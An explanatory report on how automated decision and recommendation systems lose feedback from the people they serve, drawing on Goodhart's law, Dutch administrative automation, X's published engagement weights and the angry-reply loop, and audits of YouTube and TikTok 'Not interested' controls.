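# How deployed AI systems lose their feedback channel to the people they serve

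## What a feedback channel is and where it can break

A feedback channel is the whole path by which the experiences of the people an automated system serves can lead to a change in the system. Automated systems now rank the posts people read, recommend the videos they watch, calculate what they owe a welfare office and decide whether their accounts stay open. The operator of a system is the company or agency that runs it and can change it. The people served are those who should benefit from the system or about whom it makes decisions, whether or not they chose to use it. An operator can test a system before release, but only on the cases its staff thought of. After release, much of what the operator could still learn is known to the people served, such as a driver fined for somebody else's speeding or a student whose grant was set too low.

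When the feedback channel breaks, the system keeps issuing decisions at the same rate. If it learns from data, it also keeps optimising, which means adjusting itself to raise some measured score. The operator may notice nothing, because a lack of complaints could also mean that people have nothing to complain about.

### Five steps, and how losses multiply

The path has five steps. First, the person notices that something went wrong. Second, she reports it, which requires a place to report it and a reason to bother. Third, somebody checks whether the decision was right, not just whether it followed procedure. Fourth, the operator sees the pattern across reports. One wrong speeding fine may be a fluke, but forty from the same camera suggest that the camera is faulty. Fifth, the operator changes the system, which here means fixing the camera as well as cancelling the forty fines.

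A report has to survive every step, so the losses multiply. Take 1,000 errors and some invented figures:

| Step | Share that gets through (invented) | Errors still in play |
|---|---|---|
| The person notices | 0.6 | 600 |
| The person reports | 0.3 | 180 |
| Somebody examines the merits | 0.5 | 90 |
| The operator sees the pattern | 0.2 | 18 |
| The operator changes the system | 0.5 | 9 |

Each share is a fraction of the errors that passed the previous step, so 0.3 means that people report three in ten of the errors they notice. Multiplying the shares, 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, gives 0.009. Only 0.9% of errors lead to a change, even though the smallest share is 0.2.

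The arithmetic can help in planning a repair. Examining every report would raise the yield from 0.9% to 1.8%. Recognizing every pattern would raise it to 4.5%, because the largest loss in the example occurs at that step. If any share is zero, improving the other four achieves nothing. In practice the shares also rise and fall together, since people stop sending complaints when they expect nobody to read them.

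How bad a yield of 0.9% is depends on how many separate causes the errors have. If 1,000 errors have 1,000 causes, fixing nine leaves 991. If they all come from one faulty rule, 90 examined reports are plenty to find it, and a single correction helps everyone, including the people who never complained. In that case a low rate of complaint can be enough, provided someone compares the reports.

The channel can also lose more feedback from some groups than from others, which distorts what the operator learns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a benefits system makes as many errors about office workers as about casual workers. Office workers notice 80% of the errors and report half of those. Casual workers notice 40% and report a tenth of those. The operator then receives reports of 40% of the errors about office workers and 4% of the errors about casual workers. An operator who only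 counts reports will conclude that the system makes ten times as many errors about office workers.

The channel commonly weakens when a proxy metric hides the failure, when people have no way to complain, or when those who hear complaints are too far removed within the organisation from those who can act on them.

### Proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

Operators can seldom measure what they want, so they optimise a proxy metric, a measurable quantity used in its place. This is close to unavoidable in AI. According to *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022), the designers of an AI system typically have to write an objective function, a formula that turns complicated inputs into one number, and the system then selects the options that make that number largest. The number stands in for an abstract goal such as a satisfied reader.

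This problem is known as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart gave a paper on monetary targets at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference (Radix UK, *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*). He suggested that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it for control. He later called this "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview (quoted in Radix UK, *Big data*). *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022) credits the shorter, better-known version to Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist who wrote about performance indicators in universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

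*Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) separates two mechanisms covered by that slogan. Donald Campbell, a social scientist who seems to have found the problem before Goodhart, saw that people exploit a metric once something depends on it. Goodhart's own point was that a relation inferred under the old rules need not hold once the rules change. Suppose the number of clicks on a news site's article equals its real worth to readers plus the pull of its headline. (The numbers are again invented.) While headlines are all about equally plain, clicks track worth fairly well. Then the site starts to rank by clicks. An article with worth 8 and pull 1 scores 9, while an article with worth 3 and pull 9 scores 12 and goes to the top. Clicks no longer track worth as they did, which is the failure Goodhart described. Writers who see the ranking will then start sharpening their headlines, as Campbell would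 have expected.

On social platforms the usual proxy is engagement, the record of clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that researchers often treat what people do, what they prefer and what they value as the same thing. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly from those reactions. The paper builds its framework from earlier studies, so it does more to explain how a gap between what people do and what they prefer or value could arise than to measure that gap on any given platform.

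A system of this sort has a feedback loop in the engineer's sense. Lerman draws it as a circle: behaviour becomes data, the data train the algorithm, the algorithm determines what people see, and what they see shapes their behaviour. That loop can run without a working feedback channel, because it doesn't have to carry anyone's judgement that the result was bad. It can also drift by itself. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman recounts, participants evaluated songs by unknown artists from a list ordered by earlier downloads. Much of a song's success depended on early luck. Its popularity varied widely between identical set-ups, and its quality, which the researchers measured in a separate control condition, predicted its popularity poorly.

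Proxy metrics damage two of the five steps. They make it harder for the operator to see the pattern, because a rising score looks like success and gives nobody a reason to read the complaints. They can also corrupt the report, as when a feed that ranks by engagement counts an angry reply as a sign of interest. Operators can ask people what they want (their stated preference) rather than infer it from their behaviour, but asking takes effort from both sides, while clicks are recorded automatically.

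### Missing routes: exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people can respond once they notice a failure. They can exit, as when customers stop buying or members resign, or they can use voice, which means complaining to the management or to anyone else who might put pressure on it. Exit is simple for the person, but the organisation sees only that its numbers are falling, not why. Voice conveys the reasons, but it takes effort and works only if somebody listens.

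Hirschman's less obvious claim was that exit can undermine voice. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained the loudest. Hirschman had seen this in the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them. The most demanding shippers had moved to the roads, so the railways no longer received their complaints, and the lost revenue did not worry the managers because the public treasury made up the difference. A large platform could be in a similar position if a steady inflow of new users makes up for those who leave.

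Many public systems offer no exit. A driver, for example, cannot take her speeding fine to another agency. That leaves only voice, usually through an appeal, which is an affected person's request for review of a particular decision. The operator decides how easy it is to appeal. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reports that when a central agency in the Netherlands took over the collection of traffic fines, its notices at first carried no telephone number, because the prevailing view was that "customers" should not be able to approach the agency at all.

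An appeal route can also exist but have almost no effect. Under the older Dutch procedure, a driver who could show convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing might get a lower fine from the public prosecutor. After the reform of 1990, the driver could still appeal, and a person would then look at the case for the first time. But the law fixed the fine for each offence regardless of circumstances, so it could not be reduced on such grounds. Of the five steps, reporting remained possible, but examination on the merits was greatly reduced.

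### Organisational distance

The fines agency was one of two cases from which Bovens and Zouridis drew a wider history. They began with what the political scientist Michael Lipsky had called street-level bureaucracy, in which officials meet citizens in person and have latitude in applying the rules. Dutch student grants once worked this way. Officials knew many of their applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing, and because the same officials made the decisions, they could act on what they heard.

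Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s an official could do little more than accept or reject the machine's proposal. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage screen-level bureaucracy. A new law confirmed this arrangement in 1986. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. In the system-level bureaucracy that followed, applicants enter their own data and officials no longer routinely handle individual cases. Discretion has moved to the designers and legal staff who turn a statute into decision trees and decide what a vague term will mean for everyone. In the student grants system, an administrative court later rejected their translation of the rules on travel expenses.

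The move increases what can be called organisational distance, the number of offices, contractors or layers of management between those who hear complaints and those who can change the system. A help desk worker who hears that the travel rule is producing absurd results cannot change it, and the designer who can change it doesn't hear the complaints. Even a judge's ruling may affect only the case it decides, as happened with tribunal rulings in Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

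Officials also made unfair decisions before automation. In the old grants office, they once decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department refused a student after seeing him arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. Automation may well produce fewer errors, then, while making the remaining ones harder to correct. The evidence is also narrow because both Dutch agencies processed huge numbers of routine cases under detailed if-then rules. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. They proposed modest remedies: hardship clauses for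 cases that the rules do not fit, panels of citizens to review how the system behaves, and a guarantee that a member of staff will look at an individual case on request.

### Accountability, or why an operator would act

Even if the reports reach someone who can change the system, that person still needs a reason to do it. Accountability is a useful idea here, although Bovens complains in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word is so popular it has nearly lost its meaning. Bovens defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

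The definition excludes much of what is often called accountability. Publishing data does not qualify, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it, and neither does consulting people beforehand, because nobody has to justify anything afterwards. Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, since otherwise it is only supplying information. The consequences need only be possible, they can be informal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish, but a critical report can lead parliament to press the minister, who presses the head of the agency.

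Bovens assigns accountability several purposes, of which learning is the closest to a feedback channel. To support learning, an accountability arrangement should give officials enough feedback about their policies and the right incentives to reflect on it and improve. An operator may have only one of these. It may have excellent information but no reason to use it, or face heavy penalties while knowing very little about what goes wrong.

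Large organisations make it hard to find who is responsible for a decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. So many people handle a decision, and they leave so soon after making it, that an agency's conduct can result from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Courts and other forums often get round this by holding the organisation as a whole to account, but somebody inside must still work out which rule or line of code to change. Bovens also warns that overly rigorous control can turn agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies, which are bad at learning.

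### Malfunction or choice, and for whom

So far, this report has treated lost feedback as a fault that an operator would want to repair if it knew. A serious objection is that this excuses operators who choose not to hear from people, since the system may be working exactly as they intend. A company that earns money from engagement has little use for evidence that engagement is making people miserable. An agency with a savings target may be content if few people appeal. The Dutch fines agency left its telephone number off on purpose.

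Lerman's account, by contrast, leans towards treating the misalignment on platforms as functional and unintended, since the systems "perform as designed" and the signals they optimise happen to diverge from what people value. But "as designed" fits both readings, because the designers may have failed to foresee the divergence or may have foreseen it and not minded. Deciding between the two requires evidence of what the operator knew, when it knew, and what it did once a repair was easy. A middle possibility, probably a common one, is that nobody decided to cut the channel and nobody suffered enough from its absence to restore it. Bovens and Zouridis describe something like this. Politicians and administrators approved each change in the rules and each investment in computers, but there was never an open debate about the transformation as a whole. Both Dutch agencies later came to feel that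 they had lost sight of the people they dealt with.

The objection raises the question of who the principal is, the party on whose behalf a system is supposed to act. The word comes from the theory of delegation, in which a principal entrusts a task to an agent and then tries to check the agent's work. Bovens describes representative democracy as a chain of delegation from voters to parliament to ministers to civil servants and on to semi-independent bodies. A person who claims a benefit is at both ends of that chain, as a voter who delegated the power and as a claimant subject to it. Her fellow voters are principals too, and some of them want the agency to spend less. For a private company, the possible principals include owners, paying customers and users, who may be three different groups.

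Whom the system is supposed to act for determines what counts as an error, so that has to be decided before any errors are counted. Suppose the 1,000 errors in the table are wrongly refused claims. A system meant to act for the claimants has failed 1,000 times and learned from nine of those failures, but one meant to act for an operator that wants to pay out as little as possible is working as intended. Operators and the people they serve can both plausibly claim to be the principal, so the question has to be answered case by case.

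The law limits how far an operator can press its claim. A court is a forum but not anyone's principal, and it can find that a refusal was wrong under a benefits statute no matter whose interests the software was built to serve. Welfare and insurance cases therefore have a standard of error that does not depend on what the operator wants. A social media feed rarely has one, because hardly any statute specifies which posts a person should see.

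## Twitter and X: a feed that reads objections as interest

Because so little law governs social media feeds, their operators must decide what makes a post worth showing. Twitter, which became X in July 2023, has mostly inferred this from users' behaviour. Users can read a "Following" feed of posts from accounts they chose, or a "For You" feed of posts that an algorithm selects and orders. People who dislike a post in the For You feed sometimes say so in a reply. The ranking formula ranks a post higher when a user is likely to reply, whatever the user would write.

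### From predicted actions to a ranked feed

For each candidate post, a machine-learned model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, retweet it (pass it on to followers) and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company sets, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

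Twitter released part of its code on 31 March 2023 and separately published the weights in its engagement formula. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that no major platform had published such a formula before. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. An earlier version seems to have favoured replies even more. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, says that one reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes.

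Take two posts with invented probabilities. Post A picks a fight, and post B is a pleasant photograph.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Retweet | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.02 | 0.270 | 0.005 | 0.0675 |
| Score | | | 0.305 | | 0.1375 |

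If Twitter showed each post to 1,000 such users, B would get 100 likes to A's 50, and twice as many retweets. Post A still ranks far above B because it would get 20 replies to B's five. To match A's ranking through extra likes alone, B would need 43.5% of its viewers to like it.

The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that a user will take that action. Replies are rare, so with a small weight they would hardly affect the ranking. Weighting a reply 27 times as heavily as a like therefore does not show that Twitter thought it 27 times as valuable. If a user is 27 times as likely to like a post as to reply to it, the two actions contribute equally to its score. The formula favors posts with an unusually high ratio of replies to likes, which arguments often produce.

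The formula has no term for what a reply says, so "lovely picture" and "this is a lie" earn a post the same points. Users could object separately, for example by clicking "not interested", and Narayanan found that predicted negative feedback of this kind also carried a high weight.

### What X has published since

The 2023 release left out the trained models and the data behind them, which Twitter could not publish without violating users' privacy. Outsiders therefore couldn't use the code to find out why a given tweet had reached a given person. Elon Musk, the company's owner, had promised to keep the published code up to date, but X did not, according to Social Media Today. X released a new version on 20 January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Musk's pledge to release another every four weeks. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media research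 institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that partial code would bring clarity, partly because it was unclear how X's AI model Grok affected the ranking.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the working weights followed on 13 August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's reading of the code, describes a model that now predicts about sixty things a user might do with a post. A like still had a weight of 0.5, but the weight of a reply had fallen to 5. With those two weights alone, post A would still outscore post B, by 0.125 to 0.075.

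X has kept adjusting the weights. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December a like was worth 0.708, and X had begun to check for labels on posts that push people to reply. A labeled post is supposed to earn nothing for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code.

### What users said about the tweets chosen for them

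Published weights show what the operator rewards, but not whether users like the result. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, put that question to 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, some weeks before the code release. They preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses and planned analysis on record in advance, and PNAS Nexus published it in 2025.

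Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, and comparing the algorithm's selection with their own chronological feed removes much of that effect.

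Participants then rated the tweets in random order. They judged what emotions the author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the tweet's leaning, its hostility to a political out-group, and how it made them feel about each side. The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

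| Measure | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Reader's feeling about own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |

The results are unlikely to be due to chance. The team tested 26 outcomes, and every result that was significant at the usual threshold remained significant after a strict correction for running so many tests. The pattern was much the same when GPT-4, rather than the readers, rated the tweets.

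Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithmic feed to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms choose algorithms partly by whether users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked for them. Twitter had reported in *Ranking Tweets with TensorFlow*, a 2019 post on the blog of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, that both its metrics and its user surveys showed more satisfaction when the best tweets came first. Both findings can be true, because Twitter was describing the whole timeline as it stood four years earlier, and people may well like a ranked timeline while disliking the political tweets in it.

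The researchers also used the tweets they had already collected to assemble an alternative feed for each person, made up of the tweets that person said they valued most. These feeds contained less anger, partisanship and hostility to the other side, but they also seemed to favour tweets that agreed with the reader's politics. The result is exploratory because nobody used the feeds, and an operator that ranked by stated preference for months might get a different result.

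### Why an angry reply brings more of the same

Ten tweets collected at one moment cannot show how the algorithm came to choose them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in users' behaviour. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and used a standard scale to ask about 19 values, including tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A language model fine-tuned on human judgements then labelled the values expressed in posts, so that the team could compare each person's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by the posts they were shown. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation.

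Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.302. But among those posts, the values that the algorithm tended to promote into the For You feed ran slightly against the users' own, at −0.150. The researchers then looked at what participants had done over the following 24 hours:

| Match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
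| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |

People liked and reposted things they agreed with. Their replies had almost no relation to their values, and for Democrats the relation was slightly negative. Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, but the 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users reply to posts that offend them, and that the algorithm learns from those replies to promote more such posts.

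Suppose a user sees a post that mocks nurses and replies that it is cruel and untrue. The system records her reply, and when the model next scores a similar post for her, its predicted probability that she will reply rises from, say, 1% to 3%. Replies have a weight of 13.5, so this adds 0.27 to the post's score, as much as a rise of 54 percentage points in the probability that she will like it. The post moves up her feed, she sees more posts that mock nurses, and some of them provoke her to reply again.

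A lost report had no effect in the previous section's table of 1,000 errors, but here a user who replies to object gets a worse feed than if she had scrolled past. The users who object most often therefore see the most posts they object to. She may not think of her reply as a complaint to X, since she addressed it to the author of the post. Users also seem to underrate the problem. When Epstein and colleagues asked participants which values they thought the algorithm promoted, the answers slightly matched the participants' own values (0.162 for Republicans and 0.031 for Democrats), but the real figures were negative.

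The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The engagement data came from 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those actions were replies, the argument about replies rests on about 65 of them. The study did not manipulate replies to see whether the feed changed, and according to the paper, the mechanism still needs a causal test. A preregistered replication again found a negative match for Democrats (−0.199), but a very small positive one for Republicans (0.037). Stanford HAI's summary, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes too far when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper found this for replies at most, and only among Democrats.

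The partisan gap could also arise because X carries more right-leaning posts and more engagement with them, in which case the algorithm would promote conservative values to everyone, however they reply. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. They found that switching to the algorithmic feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction, which lends this explanation some support. Both explanations could be true.

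The best evidence for the loop may be an admission by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). After the study came out, Bier wrote that "we were aware that angry replies were causing people to see more" of such content, and called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. He did not say when X found the pattern or how long it took to act.

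Bier said the fix was to boost the reply predictor for friends' posts and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but gave no method for that figure. *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the change on 13 July, five weeks before the study appeared, so the study cannot have forced it. Bier called it a "15x boost", but in the code that JOPR examined, X adds 15 to the basic weight of 5 when two people follow each other and the post is an original one, which makes the weight four times as large.

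Having more posts from friends compete for the feed's limited places would help by leaving fewer for strangers who provoke, but an angry reply to a stranger still counts in the stranger's favour. The newer labels on posts that try to attract replies address the problem more directly. However, they depend on what the author seems to be doing, so a sincere post that many people find hateful could still rank higher because of their objections.

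### A feed that turns down the loudest accounts

X's critics can't test a different ranking on X, but Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University used it for a field experiment, published in Nature in May 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the team recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed imitated the engagement ranking of the large platforms, and another was chronological. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users. It lowered the ranking of accounts that post a great deal, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and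 constructive dialogue more likely.

The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. This could discourage complaints, since people have less reason to speak up if they think nobody else minds.

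The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic and outraged posts relative to the engagement feed. Its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did, but only after the election. Brady takes this as evidence against the common assumption that a less toxic feed must be less enjoyable. The result may not carry over to X, given that timing and the fact that Bluesky's users lean left.

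In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, Brady says that the feed involves no "top-down decision about content" and only evens out how much different users are heard. That is hard to reconcile with making toxic posts less likely to appear, since somebody has to define toxic. Still, the method is practical because it limits how much provocation users see without having to determine whether a reply was angry.

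### Does behaviour reveal what people want?

An economist might object to this criticism on the grounds that what people do reveals their preferences better than what they say. Someone who says in a survey that she wants thoughtful journalism, but spends the evening in quarrels, has arguably shown that she prefers quarrels. Some evidence supports this view. Milli and colleagues cite randomised tests at Twitter in which people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, and Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithmic feed increased engagement. Users who disliked it could switch to the chronological one.

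The argument works best for choices between known alternatives, such as which newspaper to buy. A reply is a reaction to something already on the screen, so the operator can infer from it that the post was provoking, but not that the reader would have asked for it. In the X data, likes and reposts agreed quite well with the values people stated in surveys, and only replies did not. The company still has to decide how much each kind of behaviour should count, because the behaviour alone doesn't determine that.

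Time spent is harder to dismiss as a sign of interest because staying is partly a choice, but people also stay to finish arguments they regret starting.

Surveys have their own faults, which affect the two studies to different degrees. Milli and colleagues asked about particular tweets that participants had just read, which leaves less room for flattering generalities, though answering still required no sacrifice. Epstein and colleagues asked about broad values. A feed that does not match those values has not necessarily failed, because what people value can differ from what they want to read, even when they answer honestly. Someone who cares deeply about nature may want to read about an oil spill.

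When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) chose which values their feed should promote, the resulting order had no correlation with that of the engagement feed. It is less clear whether ranking by stated values would make the feed better. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which people see only their own values would be "a very scary and dark reality", and speculated, admittedly without data, that many people would choose to see a diverse set of posts if asked.

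A more direct test is to change the feed and see what people do and say afterwards. On Bluesky, a feed with less outrage did not disappoint users, as it should have if they wanted the outrage. The engagement feed there also did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford discusses a trial of alternative rankings on three platforms. Engagement fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on Twitter, and the researchers do not know why. Stafford guesses that Twitter had already provoked its users so much that provocation no longer kept them engaged, so a calmer feed was a relief.

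On this evidence, engagement ranking probably overstates how much people want divisive politics. That is a good reason to check behaviour against surveys, though not to discard it in favour of them. X already has a place to run surveys, since the code that JOPR examined puts any user survey twelfth in the feed.

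## YouTube: controls and surveys meant to let viewers object

YouTube viewers can object to a recommendation without writing a comment, which the ranking system might count as interest. A menu beside each video on the homepage offers "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". Viewers can also click "Dislike" while a video plays, or delete a video from their watch history. The effect of these controls is less clear, and two audits that tested the same buttons in 2022 produced very different results.

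### Mozilla's experiment with volunteers

Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, tested the buttons for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Their 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned what the button did. In four groups, it sent YouTube one of four signals: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In a placebo group it sent nothing, and a sixth group never saw the button.

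Mozilla used the placebo group to estimate what would have happened without the message. Recommendations change anyway, so someone who rejects a vaccine-sceptical video and then sees fewer like it might have seen fewer regardless.

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* counted a later recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the volunteer had rejected. Twenty-four research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model estimated it for the rest of the 163 million pairs. Compared with the placebo, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

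Mozilla describes a volunteer who removed a video about a grandmother ruining her bones with cookie dough. Over the next three months, YouTube kept recommending medical horror stories in the same format, and at one point recommended the cookie dough video again. DataEthics reports that 39.3% of respondents to Mozilla's accompanying survey felt the controls had no effect on their recommendations.

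Tubefilter (2022) pointed out that the volunteers may not be typical users and that Firefox competes with Google's browser, Chrome. Because the volunteers were randomly assigned to buttons, the comparison between buttons is fair even if they were atypical, but the size of the effects may differ among YouTube's users at large.

### YouTube's objection and a second audit

YouTube disputed what Mozilla had measured. In Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, its spokesperson Elena Hernandez said that "our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", since doing so could create echo chambers. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, the company said the tools stop only the particular video or channel. If so, a button that removed one video but left many similar ones could be working as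 intended and still score close to zero on Mozilla's test. Mozilla conceded that one click perhaps should not suppress a whole topic, but replied that YouTube offers no other tools for preventing unwanted recommendations, so people could reasonably expect these to work.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested whether the buttons can affect recommendations on a topic. In August 2022 the researchers ran 140 simulated viewers, each with its own account. Each viewer watched 40 videos on a single topic: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. It then applied one method meant to remove that topic from its recommendations, for 40 rounds. In each "Not interested" round, for example, it loaded the homepage, clicked the button on the first video that came from a list of channels on the topic, and refreshed the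 page. The researchers also surveyed American adults about the buttons.

| Action | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: average fall in the topic's share of the homepage | US adult users who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45%, depending on which videos the account disliked | 94% |
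| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |

"Not interested" came last in one audit and first in the other. Much of the gap is probably due to persistence. Only 6,147 of Mozilla's volunteers rejected anything, and they rejected about five videos each, on whatever subjects annoyed them. The simulated viewers kept objecting to one topic and watched nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla also collected the recommendations that appear beside a playing video, and there Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any button. (They took that measurement beside a video on the unwanted topic, which may itself have attracted similar ones.)

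Liu and colleagues add that Mozilla's volunteers may have kept watching videos like those they had rejected, or also used YouTube's own buttons. Random assignment should spread these habits evenly across the groups, so they don't favour one button over another, but they can make every button look weaker against the placebo. Mozilla's figures are therefore the better guide to how much an occasional click does for an ordinary viewer. The simulation shows what the button can do for an unusually persistent viewer, but only roughly, because it used only about 20 accounts per method.

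YouTube's objection holds up for "Don't recommend channel" but not for "Not interested". After the simulated viewer used "Don't recommend channel", nearly all the remaining videos on the topic came from other channels, as the name suggests. "Not interested" also reduced videos from similar channels on which the viewer had never clicked it. YouTube's system can evidently generalise from a viewer's individual objections to a whole topic, but it seems to need many of them.

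In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, just watching antitheist videos raised that topic's share of the YouTube homepage from 11% to 37%. The worry about echo chambers, which they share, deserves some weight. But if YouTube lets a feed narrow in response to what people watch, it is hard to see why letting it narrow at their request would be a problem.

Many viewers never tell YouTube that they don't want a recommendation. Of those who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to remove them. If people with unwanted recommendations are no more likely than everyone else to know about the control, at most about 46% of them (56% awareness × 83% use) have ever used it this way. Nearly everyone knows the "Dislike" button, but it is among the least effective controls. Making controls more visible would help. Liu and colleagues note that Mozilla's volunteers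 were more than twice as likely to object when the extension put a button in plain view.

### Controls on other platforms since 2022

TikTok also has a "Not interested" button, which users reach through the "Share" menu or by pressing and holding a video. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested it with cloned accounts. They recorded the data one account sent to TikTok and replayed it from new accounts, so that they all had the same viewing history. Any later difference between the accounts' feeds should then come from what each account did next, apart from some randomness in the algorithm.

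In a first trial, accounts with a history of watching cooking videos either kept watching them, skipped them, or marked them "Not interested". Cooking then made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that used the button. That last share was not significantly different from the share for an account with no known interests. In ten of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced the topic's share of the feed more than skipping did. In the other five, it reduced the share by about as much.

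The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again. Among accounts that had only skipped, the topic came back in 11 of the 15 runs, meaning that they saw significantly more of it than twins that kept skipping. Among accounts that had used the button, it came back in five. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, a word that fits someone trying to give up betting better than someone who has become interested in cooking again. TikTok cannot tell the two apart from viewing alone. An explicit objection that lasted until the user withdrew it would protect the gambler with little inconvenience to the cook.

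Some ways of objecting still take a lot of work. In *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of privacy and safety settings for teenagers, one participant who reported a YouTube video had to choose a category and a sub-category, give a timestamp and write a description. On Instagram, a user who finishes a report must still say whether she wants to see the post, which can stay visible until she answers.

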